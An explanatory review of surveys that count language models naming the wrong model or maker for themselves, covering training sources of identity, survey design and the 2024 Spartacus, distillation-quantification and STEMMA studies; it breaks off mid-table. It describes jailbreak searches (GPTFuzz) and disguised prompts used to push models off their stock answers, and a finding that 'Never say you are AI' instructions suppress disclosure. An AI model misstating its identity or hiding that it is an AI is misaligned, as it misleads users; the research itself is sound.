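# Surveys of which language models misstate their own name and maker

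## How a model comes to state a name, and how a survey tests it

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and users often ask them who they are. They usually answer correctly, but sometimes they name a competitor's product. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has replied to just "hi" by introducing itself as Claude, which belongs to the American company Anthropic. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports this example from a sweep of 102 models. Since 2024, researchers have run such surveys on groups of fewer than twenty to nearly two hundred models, asking identity questions and counting the wrong names.

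A misidentification is an answer in which a model states the wrong name or maker as a fact about itself. Much of the literature calls this "identity confusion", a term from *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of the problem. That term is somewhat broader because it also covers false statements about what a model can do.

### Where the name comes from

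A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they contain no label with the model's name that the program looks up before it answers. Li and colleagues likewise say that unless developers teach a model what it is, it may fall back on patterns from general text, which mentions many other models. In a related experiment, *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models had to pick out text that they had written and to name the model behind a given text. Only four of the ten ever named themselves, accuracy rarely beat chance, and the guesses were heavily skewed towards the GPT and Claude families. This evidence is indirect, because recognising one's own prose is a different task from giving one's name, but the results are roughly what one would expect if models have no internal record to consult.

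Asking a model how it knows its name doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is also predicted text. In follow-up questions for the March 2026 sweep, Kimi K2 Thinking answered that its identity was a property of its weights and training data, while Kimi K2.5 answered that it could not inspect its weights to check.

So the name has to come from text in the model's training data or in the conversation. Olmo 3, from the Seattle non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is convenient for tracing this process because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released every stage of it along with the data.

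Training begins with pretraining, which teaches the model to continue documents of all kinds and produces a base model, here Olmo 3 Base. It has not yet been trained to call itself Olmo, but its training text is full of AI assistants, real and fictional. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model learns from such text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, a model with no better information about its name should give the name of whichever assistant appears most in its training text. A commenter on the March 2026 post reports that some older models, whose pretraining text stops before 2022 and whose later training included no name, will answer that they are Siri or Alexa. This is an anecdote, but it fits research on models' internals, cited by Marks and colleagues, which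 found that features representing chatbots such as Alexa are often active while a model answers a user.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, the instruct model, here Olmo 3 Instruct. Developers show the model example conversations and reinforce the answers they prefer, and this is where they usually teach it a name. The dose is tiny. Ai2's *Tulu 3 Datasets* contain the lessons for Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model: 24 short conversations, repeated over and over. "What is your name?" gets the answer Tülu, with a note that a tülu is a cross between two kinds of camel. "Who built you?" gets Ai2, and "Are you ChatGPT?" gets a no. (Another lesson has the model admit to a weakness for kombucha.)

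Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, counted 220 identity prompts among the 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's training set, or roughly one in 4,300. That was enough to teach the model who made it, but Tülu 3 would sometimes answer that Ai2 had made other companies' models as well. The training seems to have linked Ai2 to any question about who made an AI model, not just questions about Tülu. Olmo 3's training data had even fewer such examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists just 69 out of about 2.1 million under "hardcoded", the label Ai2 had given to the examples that taught Tülu its name.

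The last source is the system prompt, text that a developer, host or app places before the user's message. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reproduces a case in which the user sent only the character "1". In its written reasoning before the reply, Olmo 3.1 Think cited a system prompt that gives its name as Olmo and its maker as Ai2. Commercial apps also supply the name this way. Anthropic's *system prompts* for its Claude apps state the assistant's name and maker, but Anthropic does not add these prompts when programmers reach the model through its API. When the developer Simon Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API what model it was, it answered with the names Claude and Anthropic but no version. Presumably the name came from post-training, and the version would have had to come from the prompt.

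Without a system prompt, Olmo's answers about its name can show traces of its earlier training. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a 2026 LessWrong post that surveyed 190 models without system prompts, reports that when Olmo's instruct models gave a wrong name, it was nearly always ChatGPT.

### What counts as the right name

A model's identity has several levels, and the model can state one correctly and another incorrectly. For Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, the maker is Ai2, the family is Olmo and the version is 3.1. The size and variant in the rest of the label serve as a tier, or grade within the family. Commercial tiers tend to have their own names. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), for example, places that model in a tier above Claude Opus. A survey has to choose the level at which it marks answers. The 190-model sweep compares the stated name with the official family name,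 so an Olmo 3.1 model that called itself Olmo 2 would pass.

Olmo is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Claude is a closed model, available only through Anthropic or its partners. A host is a company that runs a model and answers requests, and a router, such as OpenRouter, passes each request to one of several hosts. A researcher can therefore run Olmo on a private computer or reach it through a host or router, and any company that handles the request may insert a system prompt.

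A model's lineage is the set of models and data from which it descends. Olmo 3 Instruct descends from Olmo 3 Base by shared weights. Tülu 3 descends from Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta, in the same way, but its right answer is "Tülu, from Ai2" because surveys go by the official name. Lineage can also run through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) describes distillation as a cheap way to pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one, and it is one suspected cause of wrong names. If a developer trained Olmo on answers that ChatGPT had written, ChatGPT would join Olmo's lineage even though the two models would share no parameters.

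### The steps of a survey

Researchers start a survey with a list of models, then look for a host for each one that adds no hidden system prompt, because such a prompt can supply a name or mask one. Hosts report how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) each request contained. A bare "hi" should come to no more than about ten, so a higher count means that somebody has added text. The 190-model sweep began with 238 models available through OpenRouter. The token check left 180, and the researchers used a single clean host for each. They ran ten more open-weight models themselves. The March 2026 sweep excluded 25 models because every available host added hidden instructions.

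Most survey questions are plain, such as "Who are you?" or "What company made you?" Researchers translate them because a model may answer correctly in one language and not in another. The 190-model sweep used eight short questions in eight languages. It also asked leading questions of the form "Are you Claude?" and used three invented names in these questions, such as Meridian-4, to test how readily a model agrees to any name.

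A survey needs more than one answer to each question because a model chooses among likely continuations partly at random, so it can answer the same question with "Olmo" on one try and "ChatGPT" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The 190-model sweep sampled each short question five times in each language, for a total of 320 answers per model. Li and colleagues stopped questioning a model at its first error, which is an efficient way to find out which models ever err but can't show how often they do.

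Somebody or something has to sort the answers. The March 2026 sweep searched for the names of models and companies, both in the answers and in any written reasoning. A bare word search has an obvious weakness, which Tülu's own lessons illustrate: "No, I'm not ChatGPT" contains the word ChatGPT. The alternative is a judge model, a language model that reads each answer and puts it into a category. The judge in the 190-model sweep, GPT-4o-mini, extracted the stated name or maker. Krishna and Jain had their judge read the whole conversation and choose among four verdicts:

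- the right name;
- a wrong name that the model states directly about itself;
- a wrong name that it hedges or role-plays, as in "If I were to guess...";
- no usable identity.

The strict rate is the share of all conversations in which a model directly states a wrong name. The lenient rate also counts conversations in which it hedges the wrong name.

### Three measures that are easy to mix up

Once researchers have sorted the answers into categories, they can count several different things, which headlines about "how many models get their name wrong" tend to mix up. Suppose a survey collects 200 answers from each of three invented models.

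| Model | Right name | No usable identity | Wrong name | Share of answers wrong | Most common wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 60 | 0 | 0% | none |
| B | 188 | 10 | 2 | 1% | ChatGPT, 1 of 2 (50%) |
| C | 90 | 10 | 100 | 50% | Claude, 95 of 100 (95%) |
| All | 418 | 80 | 102 | 17% | |

The share of models that err at least once is two out of three, or 67%. This measure counts B, with two wrong answers in 200, the same as C, and it tends to rise as researchers take more samples. The share of all answers that are wrong is 102 out of 600, or 17%, and C gave 100 of those 102. The share of a model's wrong answers that name the same rival is 95% for C. This measures how consistent the errors are, not how common they are. It means little for a model like B, which has so few wrong answers that changing one can shift the share by 50 percentage points.

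Results from real surveys are spread out in much the same way. In the 190-model sweep, about 60% of models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8% of all answers to the short questions contained one, and the median model was wrong in under 1% of its answers. Most models almost always get their name right, which the 60% figure alone would obscure. For several Kimi models, 95 to 100% of the wrong names were Claude.

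### Abstentions and adopted personas

The self-identification rate is the share of all answers in which a model names its real family or maker. It is 70% for model A in the table, 94% for B and 45% for C. A never gives a wrong name, so its other 30% of answers are all abstentions, meaning refusals or answers such as "I'm an AI assistant" that contain no usable identity. These aren't errors, because they tell the user nothing false. The self-identification rate and the rate of wrong names add up to 100% only if a model never abstains.

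An adopted persona is a different case. If a company builds a shopping helper on Olmo and names it Aria in the system prompt, the model is following an instruction when it says "I'm Aria". *The Aria test analyzing identity robustness of SOTA models* considers a harder case, in which the prompt tells a model that it is Aria and that a competitor made it. The post leaves open whether the model should insist on its real name or play along with a clarification, and without an agreed right answer, a survey can hardly count either reply as a mistake. Such instructions can have a large effect. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), adding "Never say you are AI" to the system prompt cut the share of interactions in which models disclosed that they were AI to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus fell from close to 90% to below 5%. Both LessWrong sweeps therefore left the system prompt empty,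 because a wrong name is only interesting if the model wasn't told to use it.

### The dispute over the word "confusion"

*Some models don't identify with their official name* contains an objection to calling every mismatch "identity confusion". The term assumes that the official name is the model's true identity, which may be wrong for some personas. A persona that moves easily from one model to another can arguably still claim to be itself on the new weights. *Who do LLMs self identify as* describes a spectrum from personas bound to one set of weights to personas that could run on almost any. It places a model that infers it is Claude from training data heavily shaped by Claude somewhere in between.

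Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model saw no examples of German replies, but it answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. A name can therefore affect behaviour, and a model that answers "Claude" may have adopted more than the name. The word "confusion" also doesn't describe Kimi K2.5 well, because almost all its wrong answers give the same name. It better describes Perceptron Mk1, which gave wrong names in 88% of its answers in the 190-model sweep and spread them over more than a dozen identities.

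A survey can still compare the name in the answer with the name on the product without deciding who, if anyone, the persona is. Moonshot AI makes Kimi K2.5 whatever one thinks about personas, so a user who reads that Anthropic made it is misinformed about the product. The 190-model sweep does this, reporting "mismatches" with the official family name. The objection does apply to anyone who treats a high mismatch rate as proof that a model has no stable character, because either a steady Claude persona or a jumble of names could produce that rate.

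## The 2024 study of 27 models

In 2023 users noticed that Spark, a model from the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek, sometimes answered that OpenAI had developed it. When someone asked for details of its programming interface, it gave a link to OpenAI's developer pages. Some people suspected that iFlytek had relabeled ChatGPT. The company denied this and said the two models had learned from similar public data.

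For their November 2024 paper, Li and colleagues collected several cases of models misstating their identity. Google's Gemini-Pro had claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. A model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had called itself ChatGPT. Li and colleagues wanted to count how many models make such errors and determine whether the cause was reuse of another company's model or "hallucination", the usual term for false statements that a model produces fluently. The 27 models are now old, so the count is mostly of historical interest. The question of cause still matters because people suspect reuse whenever a model gives a rival's name.

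### The documents and the questions

The study had three phases. In the first, Li and colleagues gathered official documentation and technical reports for each model and had a language model extract what the developers claimed about architecture and training data. They checked by hand that the documents came from the developers. They left out any model whose maker openly said it relied on another company's service.

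In the second phase, the identity test, the researchers took questions from the internet, removed duplicates and had a language model write more, for a total of 77. They reworded questions because some developers train their models to give a set answer to the obvious ones, and an unusual phrasing might get past it. One rewriting rule was to question models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and Chinese models in English. The Gemini-Pro case shows why this seemed promising. A judge model then classified each answer, and according to the published protocol, questioning stopped at a model's first error.

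The judge could choose among six types of confusion.

| Type | What the model gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Its own name or version | GPT-4 answers that it is GPT-3 |
| Reference | Links, documents or tools | Spark gives a link to OpenAI's developer pages |
| Capabilities | What it can do | A general text model answers that it can diagnose illness |
| Profile | Its purpose, design or background | A model gives a vague or wrong description of itself |
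| Relationship | Its ties to a company | A Google chatbot answers that it is a Baidu product |
| Creation | Who made it | Gemini-Pro answers that Baidu made it |

Only self-identification, relationship and creation errors involve a wrong name or maker. The last two are hard to tell apart, since the paper's examples of a relationship error include a model answering that OpenAI developed it. Profile confusion covers answers such as "a state-of-the-art AI system designed for various tasks", which most later surveys would count as an abstention. Li and colleagues said they would concentrate on explicit confusion, where a model clearly refers to somebody else's product, and they classed profile errors as not explicit. Their results nevertheless include profile errors, so their count covers some answers that don't give a wrong name or maker.

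### Seven of 27

Seven of the 27 models misidentified themselves: DeepSeek, Yi, Baichuan, MengZi, Hailuo, Taichu and Xiaobai. That is 25.93% of the sample, but 27 models are too few to justify the two decimals. The 95% interval runs from about 13% to 45%, and even that range assumes the models were drawn independently and at random from a larger population, which they weren't. The interval includes the 35% rate in *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, where 36 of 102 models gave another model's name at least once.

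Creation errors made up 63.13% of errors. Profile and relationship errors were also common. Wrong names, the kind of error that started the discussion, were rare, and Li and colleagues suggest that companies had fixed them because of the publicity. In their questionnaire of 208 users, identity errors discouraged more people from using a model than faulty arithmetic or inconsistent answers did.

Spark made no errors. All three of its tiers answered every identity question with the same script, which gives the name iFlytek Spark, the maker iFlytek and a line about answering questions efficiently. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can fix the problem quickly, and it is an improvement for users. But the script does not show where Spark came from, because a company that had relabelled ChatGPT could have installed the same one.

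The 63.13% figure is hard to reconcile with the rule of stopping at the first error. Under that rule, seven models would produce at most seven errors, and the share of any one type would be a multiple of one seventh. No fraction with a denominator below 160 rounds to 63.13%, so the researchers must have recorded at least 160 errors. Their chart also shows dozens of answers for each of the seven models. Presumably they went on to put all 77 questions to any model that had failed, or applied the rule to each question separately. If they asked each of the seven models each question once, roughly 30% or more of the answers were wrong, which would make these models much worse than one would infer from "7 of 27".

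### The breakdowns by type of model

Li and colleagues also compared groups of models, but here the paper contradicts itself in several places. Its text gives 2 of 12 proprietary models as confused, while its table gives 3 of 12. The correct figure is 2, because only Taichu and Xiaobai are marked as proprietary in the list of confused models. They also write that proprietary models had a "slightly higher" rate of confusion than open-source ones, but the proprietary rate was half the open-source rate (2 of 12 versus 5 of 15). The paper later gives the total number of confused models as six instead of seven, probably because Hailuo offered no interface for collecting answers in bulk and so was left out of the output comparison.

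The bigger problem is that the groups overlap so much that comparing them is not very informative. The 15 open-source models are the same 15 that the paper classes as having a modified architecture, so the finding about architecture repeats the finding about openness. The 14 models with private training data are also all among the 16 with public data. The two groups' error rates, 25% and 21%, differ only because of DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao, the only two models listed with public data alone.

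None of the four fine-tuned models erred, against 7 of the 23 "pre-trained" ones. Li and colleagues use this comparison to recommend better fine-tuning. But all four are versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, so this is close to a sample of one. The "pre-trained" group isn't free of fine-tuning either. It includes GPT-3.5, and Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* that ChatGPT is a fine-tuned version of the GPT-3.5 series. The 0 of 4 result is therefore not evidence for better fine-tuning, though the advice is probably sound because most models learn their names in post-training.

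Three of the 27 models are sizes of GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It had no assistant identity to misstate, so the study counts all three sizes as free of confusion. Leaving out GPT-2 and counting the three Spark tiers as one model and the four versions of Llama 2 as another gives 7 confused models out of 19, or 37%. The recount shows how much the headline figure depends on which models are included and how they are grouped, though 37% is not a better estimate.

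All seven confused models come from Chinese companies, as do 17 of the 27 in the sample. None of the ten models from elsewhere erred, but this is weak evidence that origin matters, because seven of them are versions of Llama 2 or GPT-2. Also, if the researchers followed their language rule throughout, Chinese models answered in English and American ones in Chinese, so the effect of a model's origin can't be separated from the effect of the language. Kimi was in the sample and passed.

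### Comparing how the models write

For the third phase, Li and colleagues reasoned that a copied model should write like the original. They argued that a model that claims to be ChatGPT but writes very differently can't be ChatGPT under another label and is more plausibly hallucinating.

The researchers compared the models' writing using HC3, a set of questions that Guo and colleagues compiled to study how ChatGPT's answers differ from people's. It has 24,322 questions in English and 12,853 in Chinese, on subjects such as finance and medicine. A large share come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Because these are ordinary questions about the world, the answers show a model's general style rather than what it has learned to say about itself.

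The next step was to label every word in the answers as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and to work out how often each class occurs. This turns a model's writing into a list of numbers. The distance between models *p* and *q* is the Euclidean distance between their lists:

$$d(p,q)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-q_i)^2}$$

Suppose one model's answers contain 25% nouns and 15% verbs, another's contain 22% nouns and 18% verbs, and everything else is equal. The distance between them is the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4.2 percentage points. Two models with identical percentages have a distance of zero.

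The method needs a check first, because it only works if versions of one model come out close together and different models come out far apart. Li and colleagues cite two sizes of GPT-2 with a distance of 0.9 as confirmation. The rest of their figures are much less tidy. Here are some of them:

| Pair | Relation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL | Same family | 0.9 |
| Yi-34B and Yi-6B | Same family | 2.8 |
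| Spark Max and Spark Lite | Same family | 3.7 |
| Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 | Same family | 5.0 |
| Xiaobai and Spark Lite | Different companies | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek and Yi-34B | Different companies | 0.9 |
| Xiaobai and GPT-3.5 | Confused model and OpenAI model | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 | Confused model and OpenAI model | 3.4 |

GPT-3.5 is the only OpenAI chat model in the comparison. The confused models are between 2.0 and 4.1 away from it. The two versions of Llama 2 are related despite being 5.0 apart, so DeepSeek's distance of 3.4 from GPT-3.5 doesn't prove that those two models are unrelated.

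Li and colleagues noticed that some models from different companies were suspiciously close. They repeated the comparison for these pairs on other sets of questions, found that the similarity changed a good deal from set to set, and concluded that the models were distinct. The variation would support that conclusion if versions of the same model stayed close on every set, but their charts of the repeat runs show only pairs from different companies. They treated a large distance as proof of separate origins and responded to a small one with a further test that included no known relatives for comparison, so it is hard to see what result would have pointed to reuse.

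The works they cite for the method don't help much either. One of the three, *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), compares models' internal activations on the same inputs. Models derived from Llama 2 scored about 0.96 in similarity to it, and unrelated models about 0.24. This separates related from unrelated models far more cleanly than word classes do, but it requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI doesn't provide for ChatGPT. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of the other two works plants a deliberate marker in a model, and the other uses the raw scores a model assigns to possible next words. They add that fingerprints based on statistics of the generated text, which include counts of word classes, are not robust enough.

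### What the comparison can rule out

"Reuse" can mean at least three things, and the test bears on each of them differently.

The simplest possibility is a relabelled copy, where a company passes its users' questions to ChatGPT and puts its own logo on the answers. The two products would then write identically apart from random variation, so the distance between them should be about what one gets from testing a single model twice. A gap of 2 or more is decent evidence against this, although a system prompt that asks for a different tone could also create some distance. Li and colleagues' test handles this hypothesis best, but they had largely assumed it to be false before they began. They assumed that developers acted in good faith, and their example of bad faith was a company that uses another's service and claims the model as its own.

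A company might also take another model's weights and train them further, in which case a difference in style means much less. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024), which Li and colleagues cite for the similarity of related models, reports that model families often share a profile of word classes. A detector trained on one model's text worked almost as well on other models in the same family and far worse on other families. But McGovern and colleagues also found families whose members have quite different profiles, and they showed that fine-tuning a model for chat visibly changes its profile without changing its architecture. Nearly every company that reuses weights does some fine-tuning, so one would expect differences like the wide spread among the versions of Llama 2.

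The third possibility is distillation from ChatGPT. The comparison of word classes can't exclude it, because a student model doesn't have to write like its teacher in any way that a simple measure picks up. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested this by training copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five larger models and then trying to identify each student's teacher. Similarity between the student's text and the teacher's was nearly useless, scoring about 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sequences of four word classes identified the right teacher in roughly 50 to 70% of cases, against 20% for guessing, but Li and colleagues used only overall frequencies, which don't capture word order. The students in this experiment were small and trained on narrow tasks, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large chatbots, but it is probably still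 true that a model's text can look unlike its teacher's.

A large difference in style does count somewhat against wholesale distillation. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two base models from different companies, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier trained to tell the two models' answers apart was then right only 59.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% before the fine-tuning and 50% for guessing. Heavy training on one teacher's text can therefore pull very different models towards a common style. If DeepSeek or Yi had learned to chat almost entirely from ChatGPT, one might expect a good method to detect it. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer classifiers still detect such fingerprints in distilled models.

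It does very little to rule out a small number of ChatGPT answers in the training data, on the scale of the 220 prompts that taught Tülu 3 who had made it. A few hundred answers that mention OpenAI, mixed into a much larger training set, could plausibly teach a model the wrong maker in the same way, and they would hardly change how often it uses nouns. A developer might not know they were there, since people have posted ChatGPT's answers all over the web. A detectable difference in writing doesn't prove a difference in training data either. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models on identical data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The effect was modest, but a classifier could still identify which model had written a text 46% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

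Li and colleagues offer "hallucination" as the alternative to reuse. The word describes the error without explaining it, because the model must still have seen OpenAI's name in some text. That text may be news articles, chat logs that users have posted, or ChatGPT answers that the developer bought or generated on purpose. The model's answer would be a hallucination in all three cases, and in the last it would also be a product of distillation.

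## Two studies that ask indirectly or under pressure

Spark's script shows that a plain identity question may test only how well a model has learned to recite the right answer. A wrong name can also disappear within days. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong, reports that Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot AI, called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers to a direct question on July 17. On July 20 it called itself Kimi all 10 times, and the researchers suspect that somebody had changed the service in between.

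Training can also target one particular wrong name. The post cites a study by Ryan Greenblatt in which K3's written reasoning mentioned not claiming to be made by OpenAI three times as often as it mentioned not claiming to be made by Anthropic. A model trained this way might stop calling itself ChatGPT but still call itself Claude. Greenblatt also found that most of K3's wrong names came from a single phrasing of the question, so a survey with only a few phrasings could easily miss them.

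Researchers can try to get past a model's stock answer about its identity by hiding the question inside something else, such as a puzzle or a story. They can also use a jailbreak, a text that pushes a model out of its usual behaviour, normally to get harmful content. Two studies that use these methods report wrong names in up to 82% of a model's conversations, but the methods themselves may produce many of those wrong names.

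### Searching for prompts that work

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested eight chat models under pressure: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Doubao-Pro, GLM-4-Plus, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max. They posted a first version in January as *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models* and later presented the work at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference.

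They first wrote down true facts about each model. Claude's entry, for example, gives its name, its maker and the maker's country. They also wrote 25 identity questions, with translations, about the model's development team, its maker's partners, its industry, its technology and its location. Many of these questions are indirect, asking, for instance, about the technology behind the model instead of its name.

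The pressure came from GPTFuzz, an open-source tool that searches automatically for jailbreaks. The search runs in a loop:

1. The tool starts from a pool of 50 seed prompts, which supply a context to put around an identity question.
2. It picks some prompts from the pool, and a language model rewrites them.
3. The model under test answers the identity questions in these new contexts.
4. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each answer with the list of facts.
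5. Prompts that led to a contradiction go into the pool for the next round.

The score is the share of attempts that succeed:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{attempts that produced a counted error}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

A score of 0.25 means that a quarter of the attempts worked, not that a user who asks the model for its name has a one in four chance of getting the wrong one. The loop keeps whatever worked, so later prompts should be more effective than earlier ones. It also adapts to each model, so the eight models answered different prompts.

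### Loose, strict and hard scores

Lee and colleagues counted errors in three ways. They added DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, to the original eight models, and they report all three scores only for R1 and V3.

| Score | What counts as an error | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Any contradiction of the listed facts | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Strict | A false claim to be ChatGPT or Claude, or to come from OpenAI or Anthropic | 0.25 | 0.29 |
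| Hard | The answer contains identity keywords, such as a rival's name, and the prompt contains none | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The loose score comes closest to counting every kind of identity confusion. The strict score misses some misidentifications because the judge's instructions cover only two rival companies. For example, a model that called itself Gemini would raise only its loose score.

GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 made the most errors of the original eight models on the loose and strict scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao-Pro made almost none. R1 did worse than V3 on the loose and strict scores and slightly better on the hard one. Lee and colleagues see no significant difference between the two and suggest that R1 had little extra training about its identity. Their interpretation is plausible, but they give no margins of error.

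They also checked the judge by hand, reading 100 randomly chosen cases for each of the two scores on four models. They agreed with 96 to 100% of the errors in the strict score but only 78 to 90% of those in the loose score. One can use these figures to correct DeepSeek-V3's results. Its loose score was 0.34, and the human readers confirmed 82% of the errors and 98% of the passes:

$$0.34\times0.82+0.66\times0.02\approx0.29$$

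The same correction moves its strict score from 0.25 to about 0.27. So most of the gap between the two scores seems to come from the judge's mistakes, and when DeepSeek-V3 did contradict the facts, it nearly always named ChatGPT, Claude or their makers. These figures are rough because the samples are small. This kind of human check also can't show why a model gave a wrong name.

### Base models and instruct models

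The most informative comparison in the study is between base models and the instruct models that developers made from them. These are the strict scores:

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Post-training removed practically all of the counted errors in the three Qwen models, about 70% in the larger Llama model, and a little over half in the smaller one. Alibaba evidently taught its Qwen models their name well enough that they retained it under a search designed to make them forget it. Meta trained its Llama models less thoroughly on theirs.

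Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show a higher degree of distillation, but their numbers are weak evidence for this. An instruct model starts from the base model's weights, so any ChatGPT answers in the pretraining data are part of its training history too. Post-training can change the model's answers without changing that history. The fall from 0.211 to 0.000 is therefore better evidence of how well Alibaba taught Qwen its name than of where Qwen's training data came from.

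It is also somewhat odd to fault a base model for not giving an official name that nobody has taught it. Qwen2.5-7B's base model can hold a conversation if researchers format the text as a chat, and it introduced itself as a GPT model in many of these conversations. Lee and colleagues suggest that it picked this up from text by other language models in its pretraining data.

Qwen-Max, a closed assistant model from the same company, had a strict score of 0.25, so good identity training in one product doesn't guarantee it in another. Of its counted errors, 32% involved Claude, while the errors of the open Qwen2.5 models involved only GPT.

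### The paired measure of similarity

Alongside the identity scores, the study measures how closely a model's ordinary answers resemble those of GPT-4o. Both models answer the same questions, and a judge model rates the resemblance from 1 to 5, with 5 the most similar, based on style, logical structure and content. The questions come from ArenaHard for general reasoning, Numina for mathematics and ShareGPT for following instructions. This comparison covers more than the counts of nouns and verbs that Li and colleagues used, though it depends on a judge model's subjective ratings.

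The reference is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Here are some of the average scores:

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 3.63 |
| Doubao-Pro | 3.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.05 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 4.14 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 |

The two measures agree for several models. Claude and Doubao rarely misstate their identity and write less like GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max score high on both measures. But the measures disagree about Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which writes almost as much like GPT-4o as Qwen-Max does and has a strict score of 0.000. Llama writes the least like GPT-4o of the models listed, yet has a strict score of 0.082. At least one of the measures must reflect something other than distillation.

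Lee and colleagues describe Phi-4 as a model that Microsoft explicitly designed around distillation from GPT, yet it didn't have the highest identity score. Most of its answers under pressure named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, and the judge didn't count these as errors. Lee and colleagues infer that Microsoft prepared special training data about the model's identity.

To test the similarity measure, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data and measured it after each of three passes. Its similarity score on ArenaHard rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. The measure therefore responds to imitation, but this was an easy test because the model was apparently trained and tested on the same material. Responses can also be similar without imitation. Claude scores 4.11 on the mathematics questions but only 3.47 on ArenaHard, probably because correct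 solutions to the same problem look much alike whoever wrote them.

### STEMMA's twelve prompts

Krishna and Jain designed STEMMA, published in August 2026, partly as a reply to this method. They wrote their prompts by hand instead of adapting a jailbreaking tool, and most of the prompts hide the identity question rather than attack the model's safety training. They tested 16 models with 12 prompts. Of the nine text-only prompts, some put the question into a hypothetical or a fictional scene, one expresses it in logical notation, and one leads up to it with a creative task. The other three use images. Each prompt is meant to reveal the model's name, its maker or the maker's country.

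Each prompt was used in ten separate conversations, so a model that accepts images had 120 conversations and a text-only model had 90. If a model evaded the question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote up to three increasingly direct follow-ups, the last of which asked outright who the model was. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge.

The follow-ups give an evasive model more chances to give a wrong name. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of giving a wrong name each time it is asked and otherwise evades. One question would produce a wrong name in 20% of conversations, while a question with three follow-ups would produce at least one in 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). Some conversations that a single-question survey would record as abstentions are therefore recorded here as wrong names.

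Krishna and Jain number their four verdicts 0 (right), 1 (wrong, direct), 2 (wrong, indirect) and −1 (no usable identity). A conversation with both a right name and a direct wrong one got a 1. If *n*(*k*) is the number of conversations with verdict *k*, the strict and lenient rates are:

$$\text{strict}=\frac{n(1)}{n(-1)+n(0)+n(1)+n(2)}$$

$$\text{lenient}=\frac{n(1)+n(2)}{n(-1)+n(0)+n(1)+n(2)}$$

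MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the highest rates. It reads only text, so it had 90 conversations. It directly stated a wrong identity in 74 of them, a strict rate of 82%. It gave one indirectly in another 12, which brings its lenient rate to 86/90, or 96%.

STEMMA's strict rate counts a wrong name only if the model states it in a certain way, unlike the strict score in the earlier study by Lee and colleagues, which counts only certain wrong names.

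The next table gives the strict rate for eleven of the models and the results for two of the prompts. The "nearly plain" prompt comes from a supposed user who has forgotten which product they are using. The fictional prompt asks who made the model as part of a story. Each prompt had only ten conversations per model, so one conversation changes a result by 10 percentage points.

| Model | All prompts, strict | Nearly plain, strict | Fictional, strict | Fictional, lenient |
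|---|---|---|---|---|
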